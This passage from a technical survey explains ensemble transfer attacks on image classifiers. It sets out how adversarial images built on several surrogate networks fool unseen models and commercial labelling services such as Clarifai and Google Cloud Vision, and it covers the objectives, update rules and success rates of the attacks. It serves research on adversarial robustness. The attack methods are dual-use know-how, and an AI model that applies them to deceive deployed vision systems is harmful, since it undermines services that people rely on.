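These products determine how much changing input feature $i$ favors label $j$ over label $k$, so the best change to the input is the same for both networks. In experiments, attacks transferred 98% of the time when correlations in the data led networks to similar arrangements, 33% when the arrangements were less similar, and 5% when the data was uncorrelated.

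A rotation changes the best direction inside the network. This may be why *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that changes to the pixels transferred between image classifiers, but changes made directly to internal representations transferred little or not at all.

In experiments by Springer and colleagues, replacing cross-entropy with the logit loss raised average success from 10.3% to 35.0% with an ordinary surrogate. With a surrogate trained to a limit of 1, the two losses gave 53.9% and 52.2%. The choice of loss may therefore matter most when the surrogate has many features that other networks do not share, because a poor loss can then lead the attack to rely on them.

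## The ensemble method of 2017 and what it achieved

Liu and colleagues proposed a remedy in the same paper where they showed how rarely a chosen label transfers from a single surrogate. They hypothesized that an image that is adversarial for several models is more likely to be adversarial for another one. Dong, Liao and colleagues later restated this idea in *Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum*. They suggested that an image that fools several models may have moved in a direction that always fools them, and that this direction is more likely to work on other models too.

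### The averaged objective

With $k$ surrogates, the attacker looks for the altered image $x^*$ that minimises

$$-\log\Big(\sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i\, p_{i,t}(x^*)\Big) + \lambda\, d(x, x^*)$$

Here $p_{i,t}(x^*)$ is the probability that surrogate $i$ assigns to the target label $t$. The weights $\alpha_i$ add up to 1, so the sum is a weighted average of these probabilities. Its negative logarithm is the cross-entropy loss of a combined classifier that outputs this average. In the last term, $d$ is the distance between the original and the altered image, and $\lambda$ sets how heavily the objective penalises it. With one surrogate, the formula becomes the objective of the single-model attack.

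The loss can be low even when some surrogates do not predict the target. Suppose three of four equally weighted networks give the target a probability of 0.97 and the fourth gives it 0.01. The average is 0.73 and the loss is 0.31, the same as if all four networks gave the target a probability of 0.73. Liu and colleagues point out that the search does not directly push any individual network to predict the target.

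### One Adam update per network

Liu and colleagues weighted four surrogate models equally. At each iteration, they computed a separate Adam update for each surrogate with a learning rate of 8, then applied the sum of the four updates to the image. They ran 100 iterations, by which point the loss had converged.

In the first iteration, Adam with its usual settings gives each network an update that moves every pixel value up or down by almost exactly the learning rate, whatever the size of the gradient. A value moves by 32 brightness levels if all four networks' updates are in the same direction, by 16 if three are, and not at all if they split evenly. If the four directions were independent and equally likely to be up or down, only one value in eight would move by the full 32, and three in eight would not move. In later iterations, the size of each network's update also depends on its past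 gradients.

The paper leaves open how these separate updates relate to the averaged objective. Each update could come from the network's own cross-entropy loss, $-\log p_{i,t}$, in which case the attack really minimises the sum of four losses. Or it could come from the network's share of the gradient of the averaged objective. Leaving out the distance term, that gradient is

$$\sum_{i} w_i \nabla\big(-\log p_{i,t}\big), \qquad w_i = \frac{\alpha_i\, p_{i,t}}{\sum_j \alpha_j\, p_{j,t}}$$

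The weight $w_i$ is largest for networks that already give the target a high probability. In the example above, the fourth network gets a weight of only 0.3%, although its prediction is the one that still needs to change. This weight would not apply if each update came from a single network's own loss.

Adam's scaling by past gradient sizes makes the difference smaller. It would cancel out a weight that stayed constant throughout the attack, but not one that rose or fell. Later papers describe the method differently. Dong and colleagues treat it as an average of predicted probabilities, while Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, treat it as an average of losses. The choice of what to average affects the attack's success rate.

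### Success on the held-out network

Liu and colleagues built five ensembles from their five networks, leaving out a different network each time. The network they left out, called the held-out model, was the victim. They used the same 100 photographs and hand-picked target labels as before and tested every altered image on all five networks.

Each row of the table is one ensemble, named after the network it leaves out. Each number is the percentage of images to which a network gave the chosen label. Only the numbers in bold measure transfer, because the others come from networks that the attack used.

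| Left out of the ensemble | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | **38** | 76 | 70 | 97 | 76 |
| ResNet-101 | 75 | **43** | 69 | 98 | 73 |
| ResNet-50 | 84 | 81 | **46** | 99 | 77 |
| VGG-16 | 74 | 78 | 68 | **24** | 63 |
| GoogLeNet | 90 | 87 | 83 | 99 | **11** |

On average, the held-out networks gave the chosen label to 32% of the images, compared with about 1.6% in the earlier experiment with single surrogates.

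The networks in the ensembles predicted the chosen label 63% to 99% of the time, averaging 81%, while the single-model attack had always succeeded on its own surrogate. VGG-16 was by far the easiest member to fool. The chosen label was among each member's top five predictions for at least 99% of the images, so in nearly all the failures it still ranked second to fifth.

A high success rate on the models in an ensemble did not predict a high success rate on the model left out. The ensemble without GoogLeNet had the highest average success rate on its own members, about 90%, but its examples transferred least well. GoogLeNet was the hardest network to fool when it was left out of the ensemble, and it and ResNet-50 were the hardest to fool when they were included.

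### Larger changes and more attempts

The ensemble attack changed images more than the attacks in the main single-model experiment did, with an average RMSD of about 30. The larger changes do not explain the improvement, because single-model attacks transferred no better when their RMSD rose to about 31.

An attacker with four surrogates could also make a separate adversarial example of each photograph on each surrogate, then try all four on the victim. The results of Liu and colleagues give an upper limit on how often this would succeed. If the four single-model attacks succeeded on 5, 3, 1 and 2 photographs, together they succeeded on at most 11 different photographs. The table compares this limit with the result of attacking the same four networks as an ensemble. All figures are percentages of the 100 photographs, and the single-model attacks are those with the larger RMSD.

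| Victim | Chosen label first, four separate attacks (at most) | Chosen label first, ensemble | Chosen label in top five, four separate attacks (at most) | Chosen label in top five, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 11 | 38 | 23 | 87 |
| ResNet-101 | 5 | 43 | 20 | 88 |
| ResNet-50 | 5 | 46 | 19 | 86 |
| VGG-16 | 7 | 24 | 14 | 51 |
| GoogLeNet | 2 | 11 | 7 | 32 |

The ensemble beats the ceiling for every victim. Its advantage therefore comes from making a single image that has to work on several networks at once, not from having more attempts or including one especially good surrogate.

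Most of the failed attacks on ResNet-152 came close to succeeding. The model ranked the chosen label first for 38 images, between second and fifth for another 49, and lower for only 13. For GoogLeNet, the corresponding numbers were 11, 21 and 68, so most of the failures ranked below fifth.

The result for GoogLeNet is also the least certain. The 95% confidence interval for 11 successes in 100, calculated as for the single-model attacks, runs from 5.6% to 18.8%. The interval for the ceiling of 2 in 100 reaches 7.0%, so the two overlap slightly. But both figures come from the same photographs, which allows a sharper comparison. In the case least favourable to the ensemble, 11 photographs worked only with the ensemble and 2 others only with a single surrogate. If the two approaches were equally good, a split at least that uneven in either direction would happen about 2% of the time. The improvement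 on GoogLeNet is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The ResNet results are much clearer, and even the lowest of them, 38%, has an interval from about 28% to 48%.

### Related networks in the ensemble

When a ResNet was the victim, two of its four surrogates were also ResNets, whereas VGG-16 and GoogLeNet had no surrogates of their own design. The held-out ResNets gave the chosen label 42% of the time on average, compared with 17.5% for the other two networks. We would expect this gap if adversarial examples transfer best between networks of the same design. It also fits the single-model results, where the chosen label transferred more often between ResNets than between other pairs.

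The experiment cannot confirm this reading, because two other differences could also explain the higher rates for ResNets. One is the variety of the ensembles. An ensemble that left out a ResNet contained three designs (ResNet, VGG and GoogLeNet), while one that left out VGG-16 or GoogLeNet contained only two, and three of its four members were ResNets. The victims may also differ in how hard they are to fool. Zhao and colleagues found that Inception-v3, a later network in the same family as GoogLeNet, was the hardest victim to fool, both for single surrogates and for ensembles without any relatives of the victim.

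Zhao and colleagues call a scenario "easy" when the ensemble contains models with architectures similar to the victim's. They tested this scenario with six networks, three ResNets and three from the Inception family, holding out one at a time as the victim. After 100 iterations with the cross-entropy loss, the held-out ResNets gave the target label for 90% to 93% of images and the held-out Inception networks for 83% to 85%. The logit loss did about equally well, because the test had become too easy to separate good attacks from weaker ones.

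They then designed a harder test using ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception-v3, so that no held-out network shared a design with its surrogates. Ensembles still did substantially better than single surrogates under both losses, so the benefit does not depend entirely on surrogates that share the held-out network's design. The logit loss now did far better than cross-entropy. *Logit Margin Matters* repeated this test and also found ordinary cross-entropy weak. The loss that Liu and colleagues used may therefore have gained more from such similar surrogates than a better loss would have.

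In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues used an ensemble of only ResNets, with 18, 50, 101 and 152 layers, to attack models of other designs. The table gives targeted success rates in per cent, using the logit loss and ten target labels.

| Victim and perturbation limit | ResNet-50 alone | Four ResNets |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, 16 levels | 75.9 | 99.4 |
| VGG-16, 16 levels | 72.5 | 97.7 |
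| DenseNet-121, 8 levels | 44.5 | 92.6 |
| VGG-16, 8 levels | 46.8 | 87.0 |

None of the surrogates was closely related to the victim, but the success rate still roughly doubled at the smaller limit. Even networks that share a design seem to differ enough for an ensemble to remove much of what is specific to each one. Varied architectures still help, since *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability* reports that removing one architecture family from the surrogates usually reduces transfer. Larger ensembles can help too. Yang and colleagues found that untargeted transfer rose as they added surrogates, up to 20, though the gains levelled off.

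### Untargeted ensembles and single steps

The same procedure made untargeted attacks succeed almost every time. The held-out networks gave the true label for 0% of images (ResNet-152), 1% (ResNet-101), 2% (ResNet-50), 5% (GoogLeNet) and 6% (VGG-16). The networks inside the ensembles were wrong on every image. The attacks also changed the images less than single-model attacks did, with an average RMSD of about 17 instead of 23.

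Liu and colleagues compare these figures with an accuracy of at least 12% under single-model attacks, but in their own results, an attack using VGG-16 alone reduced GoogLeNet's accuracy to 5%. The ensemble reduced GoogLeNet's accuracy to the same level with a smaller change to the images, and it reduced every other victim's accuracy further than the best single surrogate did.

Ensembles narrowed the gap between untargeted and targeted transfer but did not close it. GoogLeNet misclassified 95% of the untargeted ensemble images but gave the attacker's chosen label to only 11% of the targeted ones, even though the targeted images had been altered much more. For ResNet-50, the figures were 98% and 46%.

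Targeted ensemble attacks that took only one step failed. At an RMSD of about 30, they produced the chosen label for 0% or 1% of images on every network, including those in the ensemble. The label appeared in the top five predictions for at most 3% of images. Liu and colleagues give the same explanation as for one-step attacks on a single surrogate. Combining networks evidently does not make up for a search that cannot change direction.

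One-step untargeted ensembles worked better, leaving the held-out networks with an accuracy of 19% to 23% at an RMSD of about 17. The surrogates themselves still labelled 1% to 17% of the images correctly. Liu and colleagues suggest that this is because the networks' gradients are orthogonal, which would make the ensemble's gradient almost orthogonal to each of them. The geometry does not support so strong a claim. If $g_1, \dots, g_k$ are orthogonal gradients of equal length, the cosine between their sum and any one of them is

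$$\frac{g_i \cdot (g_1 + \dots + g_k)}{\lVert g_i \rVert\, \lVert g_1 + \dots + g_k \rVert} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

For four networks, the cosine between the summed gradient and each network's gradient is 0.5, an angle of 60 degrees. A step along the sum therefore moves half as far along each network's gradient as a step of the same length aimed at that network alone. This could explain why a single step fails against some surrogates, but the sum is still far from orthogonal to each gradient. A gradient much smaller than the others would be closer to orthogonal to the sum.

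The same calculation suggests one reason why ensembles transfer. Suppose the victim's gradient has a small cosine $c$ with each of the four surrogate gradients. Its cosine with their sum is then about $4c/\sqrt{4} = 2c$, twice its cosine with any one of them. This applies only to the first step from the original photograph, and a doubling is small compared with the improvement in targeted success, so most of that improvement must come from later steps.

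### The chosen label's region in ResNet-101

The slice described earlier, through the anemone fish photograph and an example made without ResNet-101, shows what those steps achieve. Because the slice passes through the finished example, it must contain a region for the chosen label in every surrogate that the example fools. ResNet-101 need not have such a region, but it does, and its region is smaller than the others with almost the same centre.

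An example near that common centre would fool ResNet-101, while one near the edge of the surrogates' regions would not. This may be why many images came close to succeeding but failed. Once the surrogates give the target label a high probability, moving the image further towards the centre barely lowers the cross-entropy loss. But the slice shows a single photograph, and ResNet-101 gave the target label to only 43 of the 100 ensemble images. For other photographs, ResNet-101's region may be even smaller or lie elsewhere.

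### The test on Clarifai

Liu and colleagues also attacked Clarifai, a commercial image-labelling service, without knowing its model type or training data. Clarifai returned several descriptive words for each image, and its labels differed from the 1,000 labels of ImageNet.

They first submitted the 100 original photographs and judged all the returned labels to be correct. They then submitted 400 adversarial images, half of them untargeted and half targeted. In each half, 100 images came from VGG-16 alone and 100 from the ensemble of every network except ResNet-152. Most of the untargeted images fooled Clarifai, whichever method had produced them. The results for the targeted images were:

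| Clarifai's labels for targeted images | VGG-16 alone | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated to the true label | 57% | 76% |
| Close to the chosen label | 2% | 18% |

For a photograph of a broom with the target "jacamar", a tropical bird, Clarifai's labels included "feather" and "bird". It labelled a junco, a small bird, "swimming", "underwater" and "fish" when the target was "eel", and a holster "insect" and "invertebrate" when the target was "ground beetle". Other images lost their true label without gaining the target. For example, Clarifai labelled a water buffalo "pastime", "print", "illustration" and "art" when the target was "rugby ball".

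To calculate these percentages, the researchers had to judge whether labels were close enough in meaning, such as "animal" for the target "hamster". Clarifai's broad labels make some matches easier than on ImageNet, where only the exact label counts, and its list of several labels gives more chances to match. But Clarifai may have had no label for some of the targets.

The ensemble images also had larger changes, with an average RMSD of 30.7 compared with 23.6 for the VGG-16 images. This makes the first row of the table hard to interpret. Random noise with an RMSD of about 28 already reduced GoogLeNet's accuracy to 55%, so larger changes alone could have made more of Clarifai's labels wrong. They are less likely to explain the second row, because larger changes did not help single-model attacks reach the chosen label on any of the five known networks. The 95% confidence interval is about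 11% to 27% for 18 successes in 100 and 0.2% to 7% for 2 in 100, so the two intervals do not overlap.

Zhao and colleagues ran a similar test on Google Cloud Vision, using 100 images and an ensemble of four networks with different designs. They counted an attack as successful if the target, or a label with a similar meaning, was among the up to ten labels that the service returned with at least 50% confidence. The attack succeeded for 18% of the images made with the logit loss and 7% of those made with cross-entropy. They changed each pixel value by at most 16 levels, which kept the RMSD to at most about half that of the ensemble images sent to Clarifai. The two tests cannot be compared directly because they used different services and scoring rules, but in both, attacks using an ensemble of public networks made the service return the target or a related label for a minority of images, without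 any queries to guide the attack.

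## Combining models by probabilities, logits, losses or gradients

An ensemble attack has to turn the outputs of several surrogates into a single change to the image. Liu and colleagues used an objective that averages the probabilities the surrogates assign to the target label. Dong and colleagues compared this with averaging the logits or the losses. Later methods change each surrogate's weight or how the attack combines the surrogates' gradients.

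### The three averages

Suppose there are $K$ surrogates with equal weights. Surrogate $k$ has logits $z_k$ and gives the target label $t$ a probability of $p_k$. The attacker minimises one of three objectives:

$$L_{\text{prob}} = -\log\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k p_k\Big), \qquad L_{\text{loss}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \big(-\log p_k\big), \qquad L_{\text{logit}} = -\log\, \mathrm{softmax}_t\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k z_k\Big)$$

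Averaging the losses amounts to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities (the $K$th root of their product), which is low if any one of them is very low, whereas one high value can keep the ordinary mean high. If three surrogates assign the target class probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, the ordinary mean is 0.33 and the geometric mean is 0.09, so $L_{\text{prob}}$ is 1.10 and $L_{\text{loss}}$ is 2.37.

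Averaging the surrogates' logits is equivalent to taking the geometric mean of their probabilities for each label, then rescaling the results to add up to 1. This favours the target label when the surrogates disagree about which other labels are likely. Suppose the target is "bus" and two surrogates each give it a probability of 0.40. One gives "wolf" 0.59 and "cat" 0.01, and the other gives "wolf" 0.01 and "cat" 0.59. The combined classifier gives "bus" 0.72, although neither surrogate ranks it first.

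Papers use these names inconsistently. *An Adaptive Model Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (Chen, Yin and colleagues, 2023) credits Liu and colleagues with averaging logits and Dong and colleagues with averaging probabilities.

### How hard each surrogate pulls

The attack follows the gradient, so each surrogate's influence depends on how much it contributes to that gradient. Averaging probabilities weights each surrogate by its share of the total target probability, here 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01.

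But the first surrogate's own gradient has already shrunk, because it contains the factor $1-p_k$. Multiplying the weight by this factor gives the size of the derivative with respect to surrogate $k$'s own target logit:

$$\text{probabilities: } \frac{p_k(1-p_k)}{\sum_j p_j}, \qquad \text{losses: } \frac{1-p_k}{K}, \qquad \text{logits: } \frac{1-P_t}{K}$$

Here $P_t$ is the probability that the combined classifier with averaged logits assigns to the target. The table gives these values for the three surrogates, assuming only two labels for the last column.

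| Surrogate's target probability | Averaged probabilities | Averaged losses | Averaged logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.033 | 0.276 |
| 0.09 | 0.082 | 0.303 | 0.276 |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.330 | 0.276 |

When probabilities are averaged, the third surrogate has only a ninth of the first one's influence, although its prediction is furthest from the target. This is because $p_k(1-p_k)$ is largest at 0.5, so the attack focuses on surrogates that give the target a probability near 0.5. Averaging losses gives the surrogates equal weights, but a surrogate that already predicts the target contributes little because its loss is nearly flat. Averaging logits gives all three the same influence on the combined logit. Each surrogate's effect on the pixels also depends on how sensitive its logits are to them.

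Averaging logits can still hide a failure. Suppose the target's logit leads by 20 on one surrogate and trails by 5 on two others. The average lead is 3.3, so $L_{\text{logit}}$ is only 0.035, although two of the three surrogates don't predict the target. The other objectives reflect this failure, with $L_{\text{prob}}$ at 1.09 and $L_{\text{loss}}$ at 3.34.

If the attacker uses the logit loss instead of cross-entropy, averaging the models' logits is the same as averaging their losses, because the average of $-z_{k,t}$ is minus the average of $z_{k,t}$.

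### What the comparison of averages shows

Dong and colleagues tested the three averages on three networks from the Inception family and on ResNet-152. They held out each network in turn and ran untargeted attacks on the other three, changing each pixel by at most 16 brightness levels. The table gives the average success rate on the held-out network, in per cent.

| Average | One step | 10 steps | 10 steps with momentum |
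|---|---|---|---|
| Logits | 40.1 | 57.8 | 78.8 |
| Probabilities | 37.4 | 50.8 | 75.4 |
| Losses | 36.9 | 49.8 | 72.6 |

Averaging logits performed best in every individual comparison. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2024) attributes this to a stronger gradient, but that cannot fully explain it, since a sign step discards the gradient's overall size. Averaging logits may also help because it lowers the scores of labels that compete with the target across the whole ensemble, while averaging losses lowers the scores of each surrogate's own competing labels, some of which will be quirks of one network.

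The same order may not hold for targeted attacks. An untargeted attack raises the loss for the true label, so $p_k$ in the expressions above becomes the probability of the true label, and a surrogate with $p_k = 0.90$ has not yet been fooled. Averaging losses gives that surrogate almost no weight, while averaging probabilities gives it the most. This fits the results, where averaging probabilities beat averaging losses in 11 of 12 comparisons. In a targeted attack, averaging losses gives the most weight to the surrogates that have not yet been fooled, so it may beat averaging probabilities.

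Dong and colleagues report targeted results only for averaged logits. They used six surrogates, 20 iterations and a much larger perturbation limit of 48 levels. With momentum, the attack produced the target label at least 99.5% of the time on the surrogates and 11.4% to 17.6% of the time on normally trained held-out networks. On adversarially trained held-out networks, it succeeded less than 1% of the time.

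The same group won the targeted attack contest at a 2017 competition using ensemble weights they set by hand. When the perturbation limit was below 8 levels, they used only two surrogates and gave the adversarially trained one twice the weight of the other.

### When the surrogates' gradients cancel

All three averages add up gradients that point in different directions, so parts of them cancel. This is gradient conflict. If $K$ gradients have length 1 and each pair has a cosine of $c$, the length of their mean is

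$$\Big\lVert \frac{1}{K}\sum_k g_k \Big\rVert = \sqrt{\frac{1+(K-1)c}{K}}$$

For orthogonal gradients, $c = 0$ and the mean has length $1/\sqrt{K}$, which is also its cosine with each surrogate's gradient. Liu and colleagues remark that the ensemble's gradient is almost orthogonal to each member's. That would fit an ensemble of dozens of surrogates, but it does not fit their own ensembles of four. With 64 orthogonal gradients, the cosine is 0.125, an angle of about 83 degrees.

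Cancellation also has a benefit. Suppose the gradients have a cosine of 0.04, about what Liu and colleagues measured between ResNets, because they all contain a small component in one shared direction. The rest of each gradient is peculiar to its surrogate and orthogonal to the rest of the others. Averaging keeps the shared component at full size and shrinks the remainder:

| Surrogates | Length of mean, cosine 0 | Length of mean, cosine 0.04 | Cosine of that mean with the shared direction |
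|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| 16 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| 64 | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.85 |

As the attacker adds surrogate models, their mean gradient gets shorter but points closer to the direction their gradients share. If the victim's gradient also contains that shared component, averaging over more surrogates gives a better direction for attacking the victim.

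A different group, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), reports in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* that conflict between gradients becomes a serious problem in large ensembles. They ran the momentum attack for 10 steps with 1 to 30 surrogates and found that the average size of the ensemble's gradient fell towards zero as the number of surrogates grew. They conclude that the optimisation stalls completely, and they suspect that the gradients of ordinarily trained networks have essentially random directions.

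If 30 gradients of equal length were mutually orthogonal, their mean would still have about 18% of that length. For the mean to reach zero, some gradients must oppose one another, or the individual gradients must shrink too. The mean is also zero at any local optimum of the averaged loss, where the surrogates' gradients balance exactly. The momentum attack rescales each gradient and then takes a sign step, so a small gradient still moves the pixels by the full amount. The attack would therefore stall only if its steps kept reversing direction.

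In the same study, the momentum attack's targeted success still rose with the number of surrogates, so "stalls completely" also overstates the effect on transfer. The attack was less successful than methods designed to reduce conflict, and only those methods' success followed the logarithmic trend that the study proposes.

### Correcting one surrogate's gradient with the average

Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, argue that differences between the surrogates' gradients lead a plain average into poor local optima. Their attack, SVRE, borrows a technique for training on randomly chosen examples and treats the surrogates as the examples. At each outer iteration, it goes through four steps:

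1. Compute the average gradient $\bar g$ of all the surrogates at the current image $x$.
2. Make a working copy $\tilde x$ of the image and pick one surrogate $k$ at random.
3. Move the copy along a corrected gradient, then pick another surrogate and repeat.
4. After a set number of these inner moves, discard the copy and use the momentum it accumulated to update the real image.

With $J_k$ for surrogate $k$'s loss, the corrected gradient is

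$$\tilde g = \nabla J_k(\tilde x) - \big(\nabla J_k(x) - \bar g\big)$$

The bracketed term is the difference between surrogate $k$'s gradient and the average gradient at the original point. On the first inner move, $\tilde x = x$, so $\tilde g$ equals $\bar g$ whichever surrogate the attack picked. On later moves, the expected value of $\tilde g$ over the random choice of surrogate is the average gradient at $\tilde x$.

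The correction therefore reduces the noise from using one surrogate at a time. A plain ensemble has no such noise, because it uses every surrogate at every step. So SVRE's advantage over it more likely comes from taking trial steps on the working copy before changing the real image.

Xiong and colleagues tested only untargeted attacks. They held out each of four networks in turn, using a perturbation limit of 16/255 and 10 iterations. Their baseline averaged the models' logits. With momentum, SVRE raised average success on the held-out network from 84.1% to 93.6%. When they also resized, translated and scaled the image, the gain was smaller, from 97.1% to 98.4%.

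With four surrogates and 16 inner moves, the inner loop raises the number of gradients needed per iteration from 4 to 36. Xiong and colleagues tested whether the baseline would catch up with more iterations, but its success on the victim models slowly fell.

SVRE does not help in every setting. When Chen, Yin and colleagues ran it with momentum on CIFAR-10, it did much worse than the plain ensemble (23.0% against 37.1%). They used four inner moves in total, rather than the four per surrogate (16 in this case) that Xiong and colleagues recommend, which may explain part of the difference.

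### Weights that follow each surrogate's contribution

AdaEA, an attack by Chen, Yin and colleagues, gives more weight to surrogates whose gradients also work on the other surrogates. At each iteration, it takes a trial step along each surrogate's gradient and measures every other surrogate's loss on the resulting image. It divides each of these losses by the loss that the other surrogate's own trial step causes, then averages the ratios for each trial step. Finally, it multiplies the averages by 10 and applies a softmax to get the weights.

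The factor of 10 makes the weights sensitive to small differences in the average ratios. For example, two surrogates with ratios of 0.8 and 0.6 get weights of 0.88 and 0.12. AdaEA applies these weights to the logits.

A second component, the disparity filter, acts on individual pixels. Each surrogate's gradient has three values at a pixel, one per colour channel. AdaEA treats these values as a vector and computes the cosine between the vectors for every pair of surrogates. Where the average cosine is −0.3 or lower, the gradients conflict strongly, and AdaEA sets the ensemble's gradient to zero. Without momentum, the attack then leaves that pixel unchanged for that step, because the sign of zero is zero.

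These results are again for untargeted attacks. The surrogates were two convolutional networks and two small vision transformers, and the perturbation limit was 8/255. The table gives the average success rate, in per cent, over eight victim models.

| Dataset | Plain ensemble | SVRE | AdaEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 26.6 | 29.4 | 45.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 63.8 | 66.2 | 71.1 |
| ImageNet | 46.4 | 46.4 | 49.4 |

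The gain is large on CIFAR-10 but only three percentage points on ImageNet. When Chen, Yin and colleagues tested the components separately on CIFAR-10, adapting the weights raised average success from 27.3% to 39.8%, the filter alone raised it to 42.4%, and both together raised it to 44.8%. The filter alone therefore provided most of the benefit. It helped most against vision transformers, where it roughly doubled success from 23.9% to 47.6%.

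### Flat optima that lie close together

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, start from the loss on an unknown victim. Let $o_i$ be the point nearest to the altered image $x$ at which model $i$'s loss reaches a local minimum, and let $H_i$ be the matrix of second derivatives there, which describes how sharply the loss curves. Near that point,

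$$L_i(x) \approx L_i(o_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}(x-o_i)^\top H_i\,(x-o_i)$$

In one dimension, a curvature of 2 and a distance of 3 from a model's optimum add $\tfrac12 \times 2 \times 3^2 = 9$ to the loss. Halving the curvature halves this increase, and halving the distance cuts it to a quarter. An image should therefore transfer better if the loss around it is flat and the models' optima are close by. The attacker cannot measure either property on the victim, so the Common Weakness Attack optimizes for both on the surrogates and relies on the victim being similar.

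To find flat regions, the attack takes a small step in the direction that makes the loss worse, then computes its improvement from there. A narrow dip in the loss is of little use, because the small step already leaves it.

The attack looks for nearby optima by visiting the surrogates one after another. It rescales each gradient to length 1, takes a small step, and computes the next surrogate's gradient at the new position. After visiting them all, it moves the real image in the direction of the total displacement. Chen, Zhang and colleagues show that for small steps, this procedure adds a term to the ordinary update that increases the cosine between the surrogates' gradients. Rescaling also prevents a surrogate with a large gradient from dominating the update.

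This gives conflict a more precise meaning. At an optimum of the averaged loss, the gradients add up to zero. Expanding the square of their sum then gives

$$\sum_{i<j} g_i \cdot g_j = -\frac{1}{2}\sum_i \lVert g_i \rVert^2$$

The left side can rise to zero only if every gradient vanishes, which means the image is at a stationary point of each surrogate's loss. When the average gradient is zero because large gradients cancel, the image is a compromise between the surrogates' losses and is not at a stationary point of any of them.

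The main experiment tested 31 victims, using four ordinary ResNets and two adversarially trained networks as surrogates. The attacks were untargeted, with a perturbation limit of 16/255 and 10 iterations. Against the strongest defended models, the method beat the momentum attack with averaged logits by 30%. Visiting the surrogates in turn helped especially when one of them resembled the victim. Chen, Zhang and colleagues suggest that in a plain average, the other surrogates outweigh that one. The method needs twice as much computation per iteration, but it still did better with half as many iterations.

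*Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* reports targeted results for the same attack at a stricter perturbation limit of 8/255, with 40 iterations. For the target "car", the attack succeeded on 44% of images against the transformer Swin-v2, 52% against ConvNeXt and 69% against ResNeXt-50. Randomly altering the image's frequency content at each step raised these rates to 65%, 58% and 79%.

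### Attacking surrogates in turn with learned weights

SVRE and AdaEA both try to make the surrogates' contributions more alike. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Ensemble Diversity Facilitates Adversarial Transferability*, argue that this discards what each surrogate can contribute. Their attack, SMER, also moves a working copy of the image using one randomly chosen surrogate at a time, but does not correct the gradient towards the average. It uses every surrogate once before reusing any. In their tests, a random order improved success by about 5% over a fixed one.

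After each inner move, SMER adjusts the surrogates' weights to raise the loss of the whole ensemble. Tang and colleagues call this reinforcement learning, with the ensemble's loss as the reward. All the feedback comes from the surrogates, so the attack still needs no access to the victim.

Tang and colleagues used four convolutional surrogates to run targeted attacks on three adversarially trained networks, with a perturbation limit of 16/255 and 10 outer iterations. The table shows the average success rates in per cent.

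| Method | With translation | With translation and random resizing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| SVRE | 4.0 | 5.1 |
| AdaEA | 1.0 | 2.6 |
| SMER | 15.8 | 27.3 |

This is a large advantage, but running only 10 iterations severely disadvantages a plain targeted attack, which Zhao and colleagues found needs far more. SMER makes 16 inner moves per iteration, or 160 in all. SVRE also has an inner loop but reached only 5.1%, so the number of moves is unlikely to explain the whole difference.

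The weights may also help for a reason that has little to do with diversity. On each inner move, SMER multiplies one surrogate's logits by its weight before computing cross-entropy, then rescales the gradient, so the weight cannot make the move larger. It acts like the temperature in *Logit Margin Matters*, which can raise targeted success even with a single surrogate. If SMER's four weights start at a quarter each, multiplying by them is equivalent to starting with a temperature of 4. Tang and colleagues did not test SMER without this effect.

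They conclude that reducing diversity is incompatible with targeted attacks. The Common Weakness Attack is a counterexample, since it deliberately aligns the surrogates' gradients and still produces the target label on many images. The two methods also both take the surrogates one at a time. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* ranks this approach higher than all three averages. According to the review by Wang and colleagues, the LGV attack also takes models one at a time, but uses several versions of one network, which it gets by training the network further at a high learning rate.

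Some newer work changes the surrogates as well as the rule for combining them. *ViT-EnsembleAttack* (2025) augments each vision transformer in the ensemble. Its premise is that earlier methods focused on reducing discrepancies between fixed models and adjusting how much weight each model gets.

### Weights tuned on the victim

An attacker who can query the victim can choose the weights more directly. In the method of Cai and colleagues (2022), the attacker makes an image with one set of weights, submits it to the victim, and uses the response to choose the next set.

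Searching over four weights that add up to 1 means choosing three numbers, while searching over the pixels of an ImageNet photograph means choosing about 150,000 colour values. The surrogates' gradients still determine the perturbation, and the queries are used only to choose the weights. Because the attack needs repeated access to the victim, it is no longer a pure transfer attack, and its success rates are not comparable with those of SVRE, AdaEA, the Common Weakness Attack or SMER, which submit one finished image.

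## How many models, and how different they should be

Most ensemble attacks use fewer than five surrogates because each one requires more computing time and memory. More recently, researchers have tried as many as 64 and developed a theory of what extra surrogates contribute.

### Surrogates as training data

The theory is based on an analogy between attacking an ensemble and training a classifier. A researcher trains a classifier by adjusting its weights to lower the loss on a set of training images, then tests it on new images. An attacker adjusts an image's pixels to improve the loss on a set of surrogate models, then tries the image on a new model, the victim. The surrogates correspond to the training images, and the victim to a test image. An altered image that works on every surrogate but not on the victim has overfitted, like a classifier that has memorised its training images.

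The analogy with training a model suggests that attacks on small ensembles will overfit badly. An attack on four surrogates can adjust 150,528 values in an ImageNet photograph but has only four training examples.

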